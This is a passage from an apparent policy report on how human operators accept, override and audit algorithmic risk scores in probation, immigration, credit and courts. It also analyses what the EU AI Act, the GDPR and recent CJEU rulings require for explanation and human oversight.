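Nobody has published the figures needed to test this on IPIC, such as how often officials accept its recommendations and how that share changes when they must also give a reason for accepting. Privacy International submitted its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* to the ICO on 18 August 2025. In a statement supporting it, representatives of affected clients told Privacy International that officials sometimes accepted IPIC's recommendations without giving reasons. Such an acceptance could still be correct, but a later reader cannot tell whether the official examined the case.

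Dutch probation staff also had to justify departing from OxRec, and some told the inspectors that using the tool left them with less to think through and justify. Their training, which included a podcast comparing an officer's unaided judgement to a coin toss, also encouraged them to follow the tool. The 78% agreement between staff and tool could mean that staff followed it because that was easier, but it could also mean that both assessed the same people reasonably. The inspectorate says that it cannot determine what staff would have concluded without OxRec.

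There is a reasonable case for making scores harder to reject. Tapestry's staff overrode a formula they could understand and lost sales as a result, and many judges do worse than the score when they override it. Where most overrides are poor guesses, requiring a written reason may filter out the weakest. But it also burdens good overrides. An official with a document proving that an input is false should not have to argue for an exception. With a separate route for corrections, reasons can be required only for disagreements about judgement.

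Requiring equal effort to accept or reject a score also takes staff time. Suppose an official handles 40 recommendations a day and a written reason takes two minutes. Writing a reason for every decision would take 80 minutes a day, and tired staff would soon paste in the same sentence each time. Writing one line that states the deciding fact would take perhaps 20 seconds per case, or about 13 minutes a day. The agency would have less evidence about each decision, but it would have some for acceptances as well as rejections.

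### Design proposals for professional users

Designers have argued that tools should include ways to contest a score from the start. Hirsch, Merced and colleagues (2017), in *Designing Contestability*, worked on software that automatically scores psychotherapists' counselling sessions. A therapist could find a low empathy score as hard to contest as a defendant finds a COMPAS score. They propose introducing such tools in stages with expert users who can report errors, letting people trace a summary score to the measures behind it, and letting them record disagreement.

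In *Shaping Our Tools*, Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan (2020) make a broader argument based on lawyers' use of software that predicts which documents are relevant to a case. They say that professionals who are given an explanation only receive the system's reasoning. Contestability lets them question that reasoning and shape how the tool works, so that they keep exercising the judgement for which they are accountable. On this view, a list of weights would be a starting point, and the operator would also need a way to act on it.

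*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) reviews the literature and groups the features that contestable AI systems need. Besides explanations, these include safeguards against harmful behaviour, interactive control over decisions, ways to request human review, and tools for outsiders to scrutinise the system. The framework also covers development and upkeep, including quality checks once the system is in use. OxRec shows why these checks are needed. Its formula was public and fairly simple, and staff could depart from the result, but after the launch nobody regularly checked whether the software followed the formula.

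These design proposals do not measure whether staff make better decisions, and they leave practical problems unsolved. A therapist has a strong motive to use a disagreement button when the score rates their own work, but a caseworker with forty files contests a score on someone else's behalf and gets nothing for the time. Recording disagreement also achieves little unless someone has to respond by a deadline. A workable minimum might be to send every fault report to a named person, who must reply and tell other operators if the fault affects their cases.

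### Auditing overrides

The main objection to easy overrides is that they bring back the prejudice and inconsistency the score was meant to limit. Judges in Virginia gave Black defendants longer sentences than the score recommended, and online participants adjusted scores differently by race. If staff can depart from a score at will, the agency may appear to apply a consistent rule while getting the same results as if staff had no score to guide them.

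Defenders of overrides reply that a logged reason is open to inspection, while a prejudice that shapes an unaided decision leaves no trace. The reply has some force, and the list of factors makes it stronger, because an auditor can compare each reason with what the score has already counted:

| Reason in the log | Compared with the invented score | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| "He missed court last year" | Already counted | Warn about double counting |
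| "That missed date belongs to his brother" | Disputes an input | Have the record corrected |
| "His sister will drive him to court" | Not counted | Compare the outcomes of similar cases |
| "Weekly reporting would cost him his job" | Not about the risk | Judge it as a question of fairness or policy |

The court can then use outcomes to check whether the departures were justified. Suppose it normally requires people with a 50% risk of missing court to report weekly. Staff waive this requirement for 90 of 300 such people from one district, and 36 of the 90 (40%) miss court. They waive it for 30 of 300 from another district, and 6 of the 30 (20%) miss court. Both rates are below 50%, so staff seem to have had useful information in both cases. But people from the second district got waivers less often, and those who got them were less likely to miss court, which suggests that staff held people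 from that district to a stricter standard.

That conclusion is uncertain because the averages can differ under a single standard if one district has more people whose reliability is obvious, and because with only 30 waivers, a few different outcomes would change the result. Stricter decisions are even harder to audit because, as with cash bail in Dane County, nobody sees how the person would have behaved under a more lenient one.

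Staff may also give acceptable-sounding reasons to hide other motives. "Lack of family support" can be an honest observation or a stock phrase that staff apply mainly to one group. An auditor can compare how often staff use the phrase for people from different groups with similar files, but only if the log includes the cases where staff did not use it.

Unequal record-keeping does further damage when an operator unfairly overrides harsh recommendations for some people but accepts equally harsh ones for others. Where operators must give reasons only for rejecting a recommendation, as with IPIC, the log contains reasons for the favourable decisions but none for the decisions about people who were not favoured.

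The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that nobody can now establish whether OxRec's wrong scores led probation staff to give different advice, because their judgement cannot be reconstructed. If the software had stored each officer's assessment before displaying the score, the probation service could at least have counted how many officers changed their minds, and in which direction. Someone would still have had to read the log, and the European bank whose loan officers kept re-entering applications rarely read its own.

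## What the law requires for operators

The European Union regulates operators' use of scores mainly through the AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Neither law binds the American courts discussed earlier, where *State v. Loomis* let a company keep its weights secret. Under the AI Act, a "provider" is an organisation that develops a system and a "deployer" is one that uses it. The Act calls both "operators", but in this report an operator is the person who receives the score.

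The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for public benefits, but not detecting financial fraud. Some simple scores may not count as AI, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, such as a score whose points were chosen by a panel of experts. Scores with weights estimated from data are harder to classify. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of AI exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression, the usual ways to estimate an additive score. The Act may therefore not cover the scores whose weights are easiest to display.

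### What the AI Act says about information and overrides

The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires the provider to give the deployer instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it less accurate. "Where applicable", the instructions must also help the deployer interpret the output. Article 13 does not require the deployer to show any of this information on an operator's screen.

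Article 14 comes closer to the operator. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people assigned to oversee it to:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
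- stop it safely.

These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", and only to people with an oversight role. Article 14 mentions systems that inform human decisions, so its drafters probably had operators in mind. But a bank could try to assign oversight to a supervisor who monitors the whole system, and leave the loan officers who read the scores without these guarantees.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's own duties. Overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters because an override button is of little use to an official whose manager discourages overrides. A deployer that has reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must also inform the provider and the regulator and suspend the system. An operator's fault report could provide that reason. For example, if this duty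 had applied to the Dutch OxRec software, a probation officer who noticed that it swapped two formulas could have triggered the duty by reporting the error.

If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly harms the person scored, the European Commission's *Article 86* gives that person the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | Does it require weights? |
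|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | No, but the deployer must be able to interpret the output |
| 14 | Provider, partly through measures for the deployer to take | People assigned to oversee the system | No, but they must be able to interpret and reverse the output |
| 26 | Deployer | The same people, and indirectly the person scored | No |
| 86 | Deployer | Person scored | No, but the deployer must explain the score's role |

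None of the four articles mentions weights. Arguing that Article 14 requires a list of factors is easier than arguing that "correctly interpret" requires weights, because operators can hardly understand a score's limitations without knowing what it leaves out. For example, some workers in Douglas County wrongly believed that the score counted parents' criminal records. On weights, a provider could respond that contributions or a table of observed risks explain the output better, and that visible weights made people worse at correcting the price of an unusual apartment. Article 13 also requires instructions to be concise and comprehensible, which a list of 460 weights would not be.

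### When these duties begin

The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, sets new start dates for the sections that contain Articles 13, 14 and 26. Those sections will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

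If a system is on the market before its compliance date, the Act applies to it only once someone significantly changes its design. A bank could therefore keep using an old credit score indefinitely without meeting these duties. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design has not changed.

It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. It is in a different chapter, which the amendment does not postpone, so on a literal reading it has applied since the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no systems until then.

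Article 4, which already applies, used to require organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. It now requires them to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies. An organisation could probably comply by running a short course, even if its operators still misread the score.

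### Passenger screening and fixed weights

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), has dealt with weights most directly in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022). In that case, a Belgian human rights group challenged the Belgian law that introduced airline passenger screening. Airlines send booking data to national units, which compare passengers with police databases and preset criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals.

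The CJEU allowed the screening but restricted it. Because the criteria must be set in advance, the units may not use self-learning software that can change the criteria or their weighting without human intervention or review. The judges reasoned that opaque software might make it impossible to understand why someone had been flagged. Officers then could not review the match properly, and the passenger might lose the chance of an effective remedy in court.

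Officers must check every match individually before they pass it on. The unit must give them clear and objective criteria for this check, and their conclusion takes precedence over the software's result. This protects operators more concretely than Article 14 does, because the organisation must tell them how to review a result as well as let them reject it. The judgment does not require the unit to show officers the weights, but it treats fixed weights as a condition for meaningful review.

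According to the judgment, at least five in six of the people flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on review to be false matches, so officers were evidently not accepting every result. But some of these errors would have been easy to find, because an officer can check a passenger's identity against the police database record they supposedly match, which isn't possible when the match is based on a travel pattern.

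### When a score counts as the decision

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, an organisation may not subject people to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, except by contract, legal authorisation or explicit consent. The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, limits an organisation's ability to avoid this rule by having an employee approve each result.

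A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency for her data. It gave her the score and a broad description of the method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions.

The CJEU ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges relied on the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases". Had they ruled otherwise, nobody would have had to explain the score. The agency could have said that it had made no decision, and Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* notes that the bank generally does not have the necessary information.

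Operators' behaviour can therefore determine which law applies. If they nearly always follow a score, the organisation that produces it may need a legal basis under Article 22. But the judgment sets no percentage for how often they must follow it, and the Dane County trial showed that agreement with a score is, by itself, a poor measure of the score's influence. Bank staff who refuse nearly everyone with a poor score might have refused the same people without it. To find out, the bank would have to record what staff would decide before showing them the score.

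The ruling also gives banks a reason to let staff override scores. Banks could give staff time and information, which is likely to improve the decisions. They could instead encourage enough overrides to make the decisions look human, which is unlikely to improve them.

### Explaining a score without publishing the formula

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) is about what people can learn about how they were scored. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this inadequate. Someone who knows only that the weights were equal cannot work out how her age or address was scored, or what would have changed the result.

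The court responsible for enforcing that ruling appointed an expert, who listed what the company should disclose:

1. the personal data it had used for each factor
2. the mathematical formula
3. the value it had assigned to her on each factor
4. the ranges within which different data received the same value.

To let her check these details, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

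The CJEU adopted a different test. The person scored can require an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The CJEU held that giving her only a complex formula is not enough, because she may not understand it. It suggested that a company could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) is therefore misleading when it summarises the requirement as a duty to give detailed information on data and formulas.

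For the invented court score, such an explanation might be "Without the earlier missed date, your estimated risk would have been 23% instead of 50%." A reader can calculate the weight of the missed date from these two figures, just as they could by running the score twice. A useful explanation of a simple additive score therefore discloses part of the formula.

Companies can still claim trade secrecy, but they must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's in each case. Austrian law generally refused access when it would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

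The judgment gives operators no right to see the formula and no part in weighing up a trade secret. But an organisation that must explain a score needs someone who can, and the customer will often ask the operator first. The words "actually applied" matter here too, because a description of OxRec based on its original publication would have given the wrong weight for drug problems.

### Rights of the person scored and powers of the operator

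The law gives enforceable rights mainly to the person scored, and powers to the operator mainly through duties on organisations:

| Aim | Person scored | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how the score works | Can demand an explanation under the GDPR if the decision is automated, or under Article 86 if a high-risk system informed it | Depends on what the provider supplies and the organisation passes on |
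| Correct a false input | Can demand correction under the GDPR | Can report or correct it if the organisation allows, since the organisation must keep personal data accurate |
| Change the decision | Can contest a permitted automated decision and ask for a person to intervene, unless a specific law that authorises it provides other safeguards | Can disregard or reverse the output when assigned to oversee a high-risk system |
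| Act on a refusal | Can complain to an authority or go to court | Usually has only internal procedures |

The GDPR column does not apply to personal data that police and other authorities process to investigate crime or carry out sentences. A separate directive covers that data and gives people different rights. Passenger screening also has its own rules. Under *Ligue des droits humains*, authorities need not disclose the screening criteria to passengers during the administrative procedure, but passengers can examine them in court unless state security is threatened.

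Article 86 adds most where an operator makes a real decision with the help of a score, because the GDPR's right to an explanation might not apply. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision. An article published by AlgoSoc predicts that the right will have limited practical effect because it covers only certain high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the GDPR. Its effect will also depend on operators' records, because an agency cannot explain what role the score played if nobody noted why the operator accepted it.

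The GDPR rules may also change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and they were still under negotiation when the AI Act's amendment entered into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Whether people can provide the oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight required of them. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms seem safe and letting agencies and developers shift the blame to frontline staff. He would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its staff can oversee it, before the public reviews the plan.

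Much of the experimental evidence supports him. People rarely outperformed the model they were supposed to supervise, and explanations seldom helped them identify its errors. Article 14 also requires that overseers be kept aware of overreliance, but this seems weak protection, since warnings about a score's limitations did not change lay participants' bail decisions.

Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it does not rely on human oversight alone, since Article 14 addresses risks that remain after the provider has met other requirements, including those on data quality and accuracy. This answers part of the criticism, but an agency can still treat an operator's signature as proof that a decision is safe.

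Another reply is that people catch errors under the right conditions. Allegheny County's screeners, who could consult correct records, compensated for many scores that were too low, and Siemens workers, who could look at the product itself, overruled most wrong predictions. These results count against the claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. But they also support Green's demand for evidence, because both groups had independent information to check the algorithm's output against, and the AI Act does not require a deployer to show that its operators have any.

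Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that, besides correcting errors, people in automated systems can give reasons, treat the person affected with dignity or take responsibility. A defendant may reasonably want a judge to hear him even if a formula would predict his behaviour better. That is a good reason to keep a judge, but not a reason to assume that the judge will notice a false input.

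Regulators would also need a way to tell whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the difficulty of defining when oversight is "effective" or when someone understands a system's limitations well enough. One possible test is to hide false inputs in practice files. Suppose operators review 200 files, 20 of which contain an error that makes the recommendation wrong. If they correct 12 of the 20 but also reverse 36 of the 180 sound recommendations, they make 24 more wrong decisions than if they had followed every recommendation, even though every operator could interpret, disregard and reverse the output as Article 14 requires.
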